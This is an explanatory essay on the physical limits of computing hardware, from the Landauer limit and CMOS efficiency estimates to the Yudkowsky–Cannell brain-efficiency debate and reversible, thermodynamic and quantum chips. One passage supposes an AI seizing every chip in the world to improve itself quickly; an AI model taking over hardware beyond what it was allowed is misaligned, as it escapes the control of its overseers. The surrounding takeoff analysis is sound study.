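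Dennard scaling, which lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, broke down around 2004, when the voltage could not fall much further. A transistor turns on when the voltage passes a threshold. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts lets at least ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking everything else and speeding up the clock doubles the heat per square centimetre. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry had forecast 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

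Chip makers turned to parallel processing instead. Several slow processors at a low voltage do more work per joule than one fast processor, as long as the job can be divided. AI chips are highly parallel. An H100 runs at only 1.83 GHz but does about 540,000 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle.

Distance limits the clock too. In one cycle at 1.83 GHz, light in a vacuum travels

3 × 10⁸ ÷ (1.83 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 metres,

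and signals in real wires are slower. An H100 is about 3 centimetres across, so its own circuits can keep up. But a request to a memory chip 10 centimetres away can't bring back an answer within the same cycle. If the clock ran ten times as fast, not even light could cross the H100 in one cycle.

As transistors have shrunk, moving data has also come to use more of a chip's resources relative to computing. A smaller transistor needs less charge, but a centimetre of wire needs about as much as before, because narrower wires also sit closer to their neighbours. Ho and colleagues found that the charge needed per centimetre had hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Narrow wires also have more resistance, which slows signals down, so designers place repeaters, amplifiers that do no computing, along the longer wires. In 2014 Markov reported that 50–80% of the gates in high-performance chips were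 repeaters.

### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The limit exists because the laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The difference between those two cases must survive somewhere else, and it ends up as heat, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms.

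A single gas molecule in a box shows where the formula comes from. The molecule represents a 0 when it is in the left half of the box and a 1 when it is in the right half. We can reset the bit without looking at it by slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule can only be on the left. The molecule bounces off the piston, exerting an average pressure of kT divided by the remaining volume. Halving the volume against this pressure takes kT ln 2 of work. The gas ends at the temperature it started at, so all of the work has left as heat. Markov notes that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

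One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at room temperature. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) explain in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that the limit applies to machines that reuse their memory. A computer with an endless supply of blank memory could put off erasing anything, but preparing that memory would also take energy. The limit also doesn't apply to reversible computing, which erases nothing.

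A real switch needs more energy than this, because heat can flip a bit by accident. An energy barrier of height E separates a stored 0 from a stored 1, and at each opportunity random motion carries the bit over it with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half and the bit is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ opportunities for error every second. Limiting the whole chip to one error a month requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 88 times the Landauer limit. A design that corrects its own errors can use a lower barrier.

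Ordinary chips dissipate the barrier energy each time they switch, so a realistic minimum for them is ten to a hundred times the Landauer limit. The most efficient gates in the table above use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, still 400 times the energy of a switch with a 61 kT barrier.

### The best possible CMOS chip

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could eventually become. They assumed four-bit arithmetic, which some AI systems can already use, and added the least possible cost of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

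energy per operation = (Q × N) + (c × L × N × V²).

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| c, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Both ends of the range for N are based on the four-bit multiplier described above, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any one cycle, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure assumes that controlling the calculation raises the number of transistors tenfold and that nearly all of them switch. The H100 has a similar overhead, with 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve that kind of arithmetic,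 that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

The shortest wire lengths are based on transistors close to the size of a single repeating unit of silicon crystal, and the longest on an industry forecast for 2037. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it lets through only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues considered this too unreliable for a complex chip, so they set the minimum at 100 millivolts.

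They then ran a simulation that picks each input at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale, calculates the energy, and repeats this many times. It also lets the inputs vary together to a random degree, because nobody knows how closely they are linked. The typical result (the geometric mean) was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP/J. Putting the middle of each range into the formula gives about twice that, with transistors and wires using about the same amount of energy. The simulated figure is lower because in a typical draw one of the two uses much more energy than the other and makes up most of the total.

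The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true limit has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually the value of kT, but this error is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

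An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry as a four-bit one, so dividing the four-bit limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J by 16 gives a 16-bit limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J. That is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Without the adjustment for precision, the factor would be about 3,300, which is far too high.

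The same calculation works for newer chips. Each of the 72 chips in a GB200 rack can do 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second and draws up to about 1,200 watts. Each chip is half as fast at eight bits and a quarter as fast at 16 bits.

| Precision | GB200 (FLOP/J) | Estimated CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 140 times |
| 8-bit | 4.2 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 280 times |
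| 4-bit | 8.3 × 10¹² | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 560 times |

The estimated limit quadruples each time the numbers use half as many bits, but the real chip only doubles its speed. One likely reason is that moving a number with half as many bits saves only half the energy. Ho and colleagues counted only short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and left out moving data to and from memory, so the 560-fold figure is probably too optimistic for a complete chip. But their definition of CMOS also excludes some possible improvements, such as optical connections and memory that does arithmetic.

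Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the energy efficiency of processors has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, a 140-fold improvement would take about 19 years and a 560-fold improvement about 25.

Greater energy efficiency alone would not make computation much cheaper. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even free electricity would have cut the total by less than a tenth. Efficiency helps more when a data centre can't get enough power or cooling, but to benefit fully the owner still needs faster chips or more of them. Some energy savings would require more chips to do the same work in the same time. Markov notes that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy but run more slowly.

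### More distant limits

Davidson and colleagues, who estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, also estimated how far the energy efficiency of hardware could improve. They put the room left in CMOS at about two orders of magnitude, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, and the total at about six if chips approach the Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase a bit. An eight-bit operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. Rounding up to ten to allow for intermediate steps gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above their figure of about 10¹³ for today's chips.

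Ordinary switches could close only part of that gap. By Ho and colleagues' reasoning, an eight-bit operation needs at least 120 transistor switches, four times as many as a four-bit one. At 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per reliable switch, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J even if the wires use no energy, which is only 3.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. Closing the remaining three orders of magnitude would require a machine that either recovers the energy of its switches or tolerates constant errors, and that also erases far fewer bits.

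Making more chips could expand AI hardware on Earth by about five orders of magnitude, according to Davidson and colleagues. They estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses, so the two together would allow a 300,000-fold expansion. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues deliberately leave construction time out of these estimates. If the world's AI hardware kept growing 3.4-fold a year, a 300,000-fold expansion would take about ten years.

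The most extreme limits come from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who in 2000 calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could possibly compute. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 4E/h changes of state per second, where h is Planck's constant. If all of the kilogram's mass becomes energy (E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 35 orders of magnitude beyond an H100.

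A computer that reached this speed would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to contain it, program it or read the result. Lloyd's calculation rules out anything faster, but it is no evidence that even a machine a trillionth as fast is possible.

Engineers can get around some of the more immediate limits. According to a standard optics formula, the 193-nanometre ultraviolet light that chip makers used should not have been able to print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Markov describes how they used it for several generations of smaller transistors, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Estimates like those of Ho and colleagues may also prove too low, though chip makers overcame the optical limit gradually, over several generations of chips.

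### How close is the brain to the limit?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the debate about sudden jumps in AI progress includes whether anything could do the same work on much less. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nerve cells and synapses are 500,000 times further from the thermodynamic limit than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. His reason, in a passage that Jacob Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), is that a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions across each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again. Yudkowsky infers that an AI could compute far more efficiently than a brain.

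Cannell, an engineer who has programmed graphics chips, had argued the opposite in *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022). He says that the relevant limit is for practical machines that erase information as they compute, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of it. His calculation has two main parts. The first concerns synapses, which represent numbers by how many ions cross the membrane. Random variation in a count of N ions is about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels (eight bits) takes roughly 100,000 ions. At 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) per ion and 10¹⁴ signals a second, the signals need about 0.16 watts. Cannell allows for 0.1 to 1 watt.

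The other part is wiring. Cannell treats a wire, or a nerve fibre, as a row of pieces about a nanometre long. He assumes that passing a bit through each piece must take about as much energy as storing one in a switch. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts for computing. By similar reasoning, he thinks graphics chips are also only one or two orders of magnitude from their limits.

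Cannell argues that if the brain is already near the practical limit, a rapid leap driven by better hardware is unlikely, because engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match the brain. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude below the limit, hardware could improve about a millionfold after matching it. That would be perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter time.

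*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by DaemonicSigil, replies that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. A computer also need not represent numbers by counting ions. The minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell estimates for analogue multiplication. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

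Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers and agreed that he should say so more consistently, which settles part of the dispute. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ signals a second, the brain spends about 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, some 35 million times the thermodynamic minimum known as the Landauer limit. But Cannell points out in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that a millionfold improvement would leave only about one electronvolt per signal. An ordinary computer needs about that much to switch one bit reliably, and each of the brain's signals does more than switch one bit.

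Cannell's argument about wires is weaker. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest to test his claims in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). At the time, he was unconvinced by DaemonicSigil's reply because he thought it relied on exotic reversible computers. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) summarises Byrnes's objection that when a chip slowly raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire at the same time. The pieces of the wire never hold different bits, so the wire doesn't have to spend energy copying a bit from one piece to the next.

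Another participant, spxtr, offered a counterexample. A coaxial cable 100 metres long loses 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal at 5 GHz, and in theory it can carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a minimum. The cable is about an inch thick, far too big for a chip, but it shows that the minimum isn't a law of physics. Real chips may still have trouble getting below it. Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, changed his mind and concluded that Cannell's model of wires was "likely invalid".

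Both sides could be partly right, judging by Open Philanthropy's interviews with two physicists. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological signals that use billions of molecules to carry about five bits. According to *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has strongly optimised it to save energy. Evolution could have made the brain very efficient for the materials available and still left it far from the limit set by physics.

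### What the answer would change

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, efficiency doesn't limit how powerful an AI can become. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. If its AI needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work, it could still do the work of 50,000 brains. Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made the same objection, and one suggested that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell doesn't claim that AI can't surpass people.

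His conclusion about a slower takeoff also assumes that human-level AI will arrive only when hardware is about as efficient as the brain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted this and expected algorithms as capable as the brain to come first. Developers already pay for chips that use 700 watts or more, so they don't need to wait for a 20-watt machine. If human-level AI arrived on today's chips, then by the estimates above, ordinary hardware could still improve 140-fold to 560-fold, however efficient the brain is.

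If Yudkowsky is right, hardware has more room to improve, but an AI can't make those improvements by rewriting its own code. Better code can get more out of each operation, but it can't change how much energy a given transistor needs to switch. The arguments about running more copies and finding better algorithms on existing chips don't depend on this dispute. Byrnes writes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that he didn't think the disagreement about wires directly mattered to the danger from AI.

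The dispute matters for who could eventually run powerful AI. One reader of the contest results pointed out that if every such system needs at least 10,000 watts, governments have some hope of controlling who builds one. If a few hundred watts are enough, a desktop computer might be able to run one.

### From a better design to more computing power

Cannell has another argument against a sudden hardware leap, which doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is. New graphics chips take months or years to arrive, so an AI that improved itself within days or weeks would have to rely on chips that already exist.

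In 2023 he used this to set a limit on such an AI, counting fewer than a million suitable chips in the world, enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If a human-level system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and each further level of ability takes ten times as much, an AI that seized every chip could not quite reach the next level in a week. But by the end of 2025, the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was operating, enough to supply the 10²⁷ FLOP for that next level in about a day at peak speed. The limit is now much weaker, though an AI would still have to take over all the world's chips and use them as one machine.

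Adding hardware takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that a developer waits about half a year for a large order of chips and one to two years for a new data centre. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

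Some of these delays could shrink. Epoch AI notes that xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the more usual one or two years. AI could improve the plans, and robots could speed up construction, but Epoch AI calls the effects of such automation very speculative. An AI might also design a chip much faster than people do, but the factory would still need months to make the masks, process the silicon through hundreds of steps and test the result.

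Suppose an AI finds a design that is ten times as fast as today's chips, uses the same power and can be made in existing factories. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, so the first working chip would be about nine years ahead of the trend. The world's total computing power would rise more slowly, because most chips in use would still be old ones. If all AI chip production switched to the new design at once and the number of chips kept growing as before, total computing power after six months would be about five times what it would otherwise have been. That gain equals about 16 months of the usual growth of 3.4-fold a year.

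Designers have achieved gains of this size by building chips for a single job. Markov cites chips that sped up simulations of biological molecules 100-fold and others that made video decoding 500 times more efficient. AI chips have already gained a lot from specialising in the multiplications that neural networks need. Further specialisation could remove some of the H100's tenfold overhead, but the resulting chip might be useless for the next kind of model. A design that needed smaller transistors or new materials would also require new factory equipment, so years could pass between the discovery and any large increase in computing power.

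## Could reversible, thermodynamic or quantum computers bring a leap?

By the estimates above, ordinary chips could still become a few hundred times more energy-efficient. Much larger gains would require a different kind of computer. Reversible, thermodynamic and quantum computers all rest on accepted physics, and in theory each could do certain calculations with thousands or even millions of times less energy, or in far fewer steps. But software changes can't turn the chips in today's data centres into such machines, so the size of any leap would depend on how quickly people could build new ones.

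### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't tell from a 0 what the inputs were. Addition loses information in the same way, since 4 could be 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released for each bit lost this way.

A reversible computer avoids that cost by using only operations it can undo. One such operation is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

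According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer thought a computer that never erased anything was a dead end, because it would have to record every step and would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, but Bennett later showed that a little extra memory greatly reduces the delay.

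Avoiding erasure can save energy even though today's chips lose far more in switching than the Landauer limit (kT ln 2 per erased bit) requires. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for designing reversible circuits, explains why. A circuit can recover the energy stored in a charged wire only if the charge has a path to flow back out, and that path exists only if the circuit can undo the step that charged the wire. A gate that erases its inputs therefore loses energy on the scale of a whole switching operation, which is far more than the Landauer limit.

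The charge also has to flow gradually. In an ordinary chip the full supply voltage V appears across the transistor at once, and charging a wire of capacitance C wastes ½CV² in the transistor's resistance R. Suppose the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time T. The current is then CV/T. A current I heats a resistance at a rate of I²R, so the total loss is

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².

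Doubling T halves the loss. A chip running at half the speed therefore uses half the energy per operation and does half as many operations a second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two of these chips do the work of one fast chip for half the power. von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, quotes the same trade-off from Hannah Earley, who co-founded the London company Vaire Computing to build reversible chips. (Earley speaks of a quarter of the energy, but the figure fits power.)

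The drawback is the price of the second chip. An H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Replacing it with two half-speed chips at the same price each would save $1,500 on electricity but add $30,000 to the hardware cost. So reversible chips would suit AI only if they were much cheaper than present chips, or if a shortage of power or cooling kept the owner from adding ordinary ones. Reversible chips could also be packed more tightly, because they give off less heat. In a theoretical analysis in Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, tighter packing raises the computing done in a given space more than a hundredfold.

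### What Ice River recovered

In August 2025, Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with a built-in power supply that recovers energy. The supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. It raises and lowers the voltage smoothly and keeps part of the returning energy for the next cycle.

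Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, which is the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat. A chip with a recovery factor of F recovers a share of 1 − 1/F of the energy its logic uses. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the results for two parts of the chip and the figure that simulations had predicted. The theoretical estimate in the last row comes from von Hippel.

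| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy recovered per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip | 1 | 0% |
| Ice River, adder | 1.41 | 29% |
| Ice River, array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Ice River, predicted by simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Theoretical potential of reversible chips | up to 4,000 | 99.975% |

The adder is the better guide, since the capacitors only store charge and give it back. Its factor of 1.41 equals about 16 months of progress if the efficiency of ordinary processors doubles every 2.7 years. Vaire made the chip with a 22-nanometre manufacturing process that is more than a decade old, so the result doesn't mean that Ice River beats a modern AI chip. But Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the team had focused on the resonator and deliberately left the logic simple and unoptimised. So later versions should do better.

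To reach a factor of 4,000, the logic, wires and resonator together could lose only one part in 4,000 of the energy in each cycle. Frank's former group at Sandia National Laboratories designed a resonator to recover more than 99.9% of the energy, but a resonator that lost 0.1% would limit the chip to a factor of 1,000. The group's simulations of the logic alone showed a factor of up to about 5,000. When the group accounted for the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs, the saving was still more than 99%, or a factor of more than 100.

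Large energy savings also require slow chips. By the formula above, a ramp loses only a fraction 2RC/T of the energy that sudden switching does. If RC is 10 picoseconds, a 4,000-fold saving needs ramps of 80 nanoseconds. Each cycle has one ramp up and one down, so it takes at least 160 nanoseconds, which limits the clock speed to about 6 MHz. That is about 300 times slower than an H100, so doing the same work in the same time would take about 300 times as much circuitry. Transistors also leak throughout each ramp, so beyond some point a slower clock wastes more energy than it saves.

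Superconducting parts could reduce the losses. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a design that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, for a recovery factor of 30. But superconductors usually need extreme cold. At 4 kelvin, removing one joule of heat takes at least 74 joules of work, even with a perfect refrigerator. If the whole circuit had to be that cold, a 30-fold saving alone wouldn't offset the energy used for cooling.

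Memory may be the larger problem for AI, because reversible logic doesn't reduce the energy it takes to fetch numbers. If half of a system's energy goes into moving data, even perfect reversible arithmetic can at most halve its energy use.

Outside engineers interviewed by Science News were positive about the chip but cautious about the timing. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

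### Letting heat do the sampling

A thermodynamic computer uses random thermal motion to do part of its computation. In a simple example, heat randomly changes a circuit's voltage x, and the circuit has energy ½ax², where the designer chooses a. The larger a is, the more strongly the circuit pulls the voltage back towards zero. Once the circuit settles, the average value of x² is kT/a. Measuring how widely the voltage varies therefore gives 1/a, so the circuit has done a division without any arithmetic.

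If many such circuits influence one another, the same measurement gives the inverse of a whole matrix (a table of numbers). *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and its limits. Many AI methods, such as image generators, also need random samples that follow a particular pattern. An ordinary chip must calculate these samples, whereas a thermodynamic computer with the right couplings between its circuits produces them just by running.

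The best-known estimate of the possible gain comes from *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025), which describes a simulated thermodynamic computer that recognises handwritten digits. It has 74 fluctuating units and about 63,000 adjustable parameters, most of which set how strongly the units respond to the image's 784 pixels and to one another. Whitelam first trained an ordinary neural network, then adjusted the simulated computer's parameters until its units tended to imitate the network's internal values at a set moment. The simulated computer got 92.0% of the digits right, compared with 97.3% for the neural network.

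The network needs 26,432 multiplications and additions per image. At one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) each, these use about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules. Whitelam estimates that a physical version of the thermodynamic computer would use about 100,000 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which would make it more than ten million times as efficient.

This estimate counts the energy of the input signals, the couplings and the heat given off, but not the energy used by the equipment around the computer. If each pixel is an eight-bit number in main memory, and reading one bit takes 5,000 femtojoules, fetching the image takes about 31 nanojoules, which is more than all the neural network's arithmetic takes. Adding the energy for fetching the image to both sides of the comparison cuts the advantage from over ten million to less than two.

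Larger models do much more arithmetic for each piece of input, so fetching the input matters less. The difficulty for them is the number of couplings. Existing thermodynamic machines are small electrical circuits in which every coupling is a physical part that takes no energy to maintain while the machine runs. A model the size of Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, would need about 16 million times as many adjustable parts as Whitelam's simulated computer. A smaller machine could reuse its parts by loading new values from memory, but it would have to spend energy moving the data, as ordinary chips do.

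The accuracy gap has almost closed since then. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, 2026), a simulated machine with the same number of units got 97.25% of images right with a single run per image. Switching the couplings on gradually, rather than suddenly, reduced the waste more than tenfold without reducing accuracy. At the best setting, the machine reached at least 61% of the highest efficiency that thermodynamics allows for its running time, but it took about 2.4 times as long as with sudden switching. Strengthening the couplings and adding noise made it faster at the same accuracy, but it then gave off more heat.

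Rolandi and colleagues show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. They multiply the energy wasted, the running time and a measure of how far the result falls short of the best possible accuracy. The product can't fall below a minimum that depends on the temperature, the device, and how far the calculation has to move the voltages from their starting pattern. For a result of given quality, halving the time at least doubles the minimum waste. Reaching the minimum requires knowing the answer in advance, so the researchers designed procedures that come fairly close without it.

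Precise answers also take a long time, because the error in an average of random samples shrinks only with the square root of the sampling time. Each extra decimal digit takes 100 times as long. Neural networks tolerate rough numbers, so they suit these machines better than accounting or engineering does. So far, small circuits have only done tasks such as matrix inversion, and the ten-million-fold figure is for a machine that has only been simulated.

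### Fewer steps, but slow ones

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. Measuring the qubits gives only one string, and strings with larger amplitudes are more likely to appear, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and read out the right one. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out while those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem.

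The speedup from a quantum computer is exponential for a few problems with the right mathematical structure. These include factoring large numbers, which would break widely used encryption, and simulating molecules and materials, which are themselves quantum systems. The speedup is only quadratic for a search with no structure to exploit. Grover's algorithm finds one correct item among N in about 0.8√N steps, so a million candidates take roughly 800 steps, compared with an average of 500,000 for an ordinary search. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do much better for such a search.

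Today's quantum computers make too many errors for most of these uses. In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a December 2025 keynote on Quantum Frontiers, the physicist John Preskill says present machines can run thousands of two-qubit operations, but many applications will need billions or trillions. The best superconducting machines make about one error per thousand operations. At that rate, only about 2% of runs with 4,000 operations would be free of errors, and a run with a billion would have almost no chance.

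Error correction solves this by spreading each reliable qubit over many physical ones and checking them repeatedly. One round of checks takes about a microsecond on some solid-state machines and about a millisecond on neutral-atom machines. An H100 completes more than a thousand clock cycles in a microsecond and performs hundreds of thousands of operations in each cycle.

These delays can cancel out a quadratic gain. Suppose checking one candidate takes 1,000 operations. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can check 4 × 10¹¹ candidates a second. Suppose the quantum computer must do its 1,000 operations one after another, and each takes 10 microseconds with error correction. It then needs a hundredth of a second per check. The two machines finish together when

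N ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = √N × 0.01,

which gives √N = 4 × 10⁹, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹ candidates. At that size, both machines take 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 15 months. The quantum computer wins only on searches that take longer than that.

Using 10,000 H100s instead of one would make the break-even time 10,000 times as long, or almost 13,000 years, because the chips divide the work between them. Extra quantum computers help less, because splitting a search between 10,000 of them makes it only 100 times faster. For a quantum computer to beat a single H100 on a search that takes one day, its operations would have to be about 20 times faster than in this example. An exponential speedup outweighs any fixed difference in speed as problems get larger, so the important question for AI is whether training or running a model has the kind of structure that allows one.

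### Would a quantum computer help machine learning?

Language models mostly multiply large tables of ordinary numbers. Quantum algorithms could in theory do some related algebra exponentially faster, but they generally assume that the data are already in quantum form. Loading the data can take more time than the faster calculation saves. If a quantum computer needed a single 10-microsecond step to load each token, reading 15 trillion tokens once would take almost five years.

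Some of the theoretical gains have also disappeared on closer study. In 2018 the computer scientist Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary algorithm with similar access to the data could come close to a well-known quantum method for recommending products. The supposed exponential advantage had come largely from assuming that only the quantum computer had convenient access to the data.

Recent evidence is more favourable for problems that are themselves quantum. According to Quantum Frontiers, processors from Quantinuum and Google have simulated interacting electrons on a six-by-six grid, which is well beyond what ordinary computers can simulate exactly. The results differed from those of the best approximate methods, and one of the teams argues that the quantum results are more trustworthy. Preskill expects data from quantum experiments and simulations to help ordinary AI predict the properties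 of new molecules and materials, because AI currently has too few examples to learn from.

That would make a quantum computer a valuable source of training data for chemistry, but it wouldn't make AI more capable in general. Preskill notes that chemistry and materials methods that run on ordinary computers have been improving rapidly, mostly through better algorithms, and asks whether AI will outcompete quantum computing.

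### From a working device to a leap

Reversible chips have the easiest route to production, since Ice River was made in an existing type of factory. Software may not be a great obstacle either, because Vaire plans to hide the reversible parts inside the chip so that ordinary programs run unchanged, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. Design tools are a weaker point, and Vaire's engineers designed much of Ice River by hand because automated tools for such circuits were lacking. *RENESIS* is an attempt to fill that gap by converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and working out whether the energy recovered is worth the extra wires and steps.

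Thermodynamic computers would need new chips, new ways to train models and probably a new kind of memory close to the couplings. Quantum computers need the most, including far more qubits and, for many designs, powerful refrigeration.

Even conventional improvements take years to get from the laboratory to the market. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip technology with nearly twice the transistor density of its 2021 design and up to 70% better energy efficiency. It could reach the market within about five years (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). In 2025 Vaire hoped to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In April 2026 Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the company's early silicon as proof of concept, and Vaire had a small team and only seed funding. Even Vaire's own ambitious forecast, that all computing will be reversible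 in 15 years, does not describe a sudden change.

AI could shorten the design stage. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, describes Frostbite, a processor that AI agents designed for a startup. In tests before any physical chip existed, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core, a simple processor that handles instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio was 3.83. These are large gains for a new design, but the in-order core is a modest baseline, and the agents were working with ordinary digital logic.

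Suppose a new kind of chip needs five rounds of prototypes, each with a year of design followed by six months of manufacturing and testing. That takes seven and a half years. If AI cuts each year of design to a month, the total is still almost three years. Better simulations might reduce the number of rounds, but engineers can't skip the physical tests. For Ice River, simulations predicted a recovery factor of 2, but the adder achieved 1.41.

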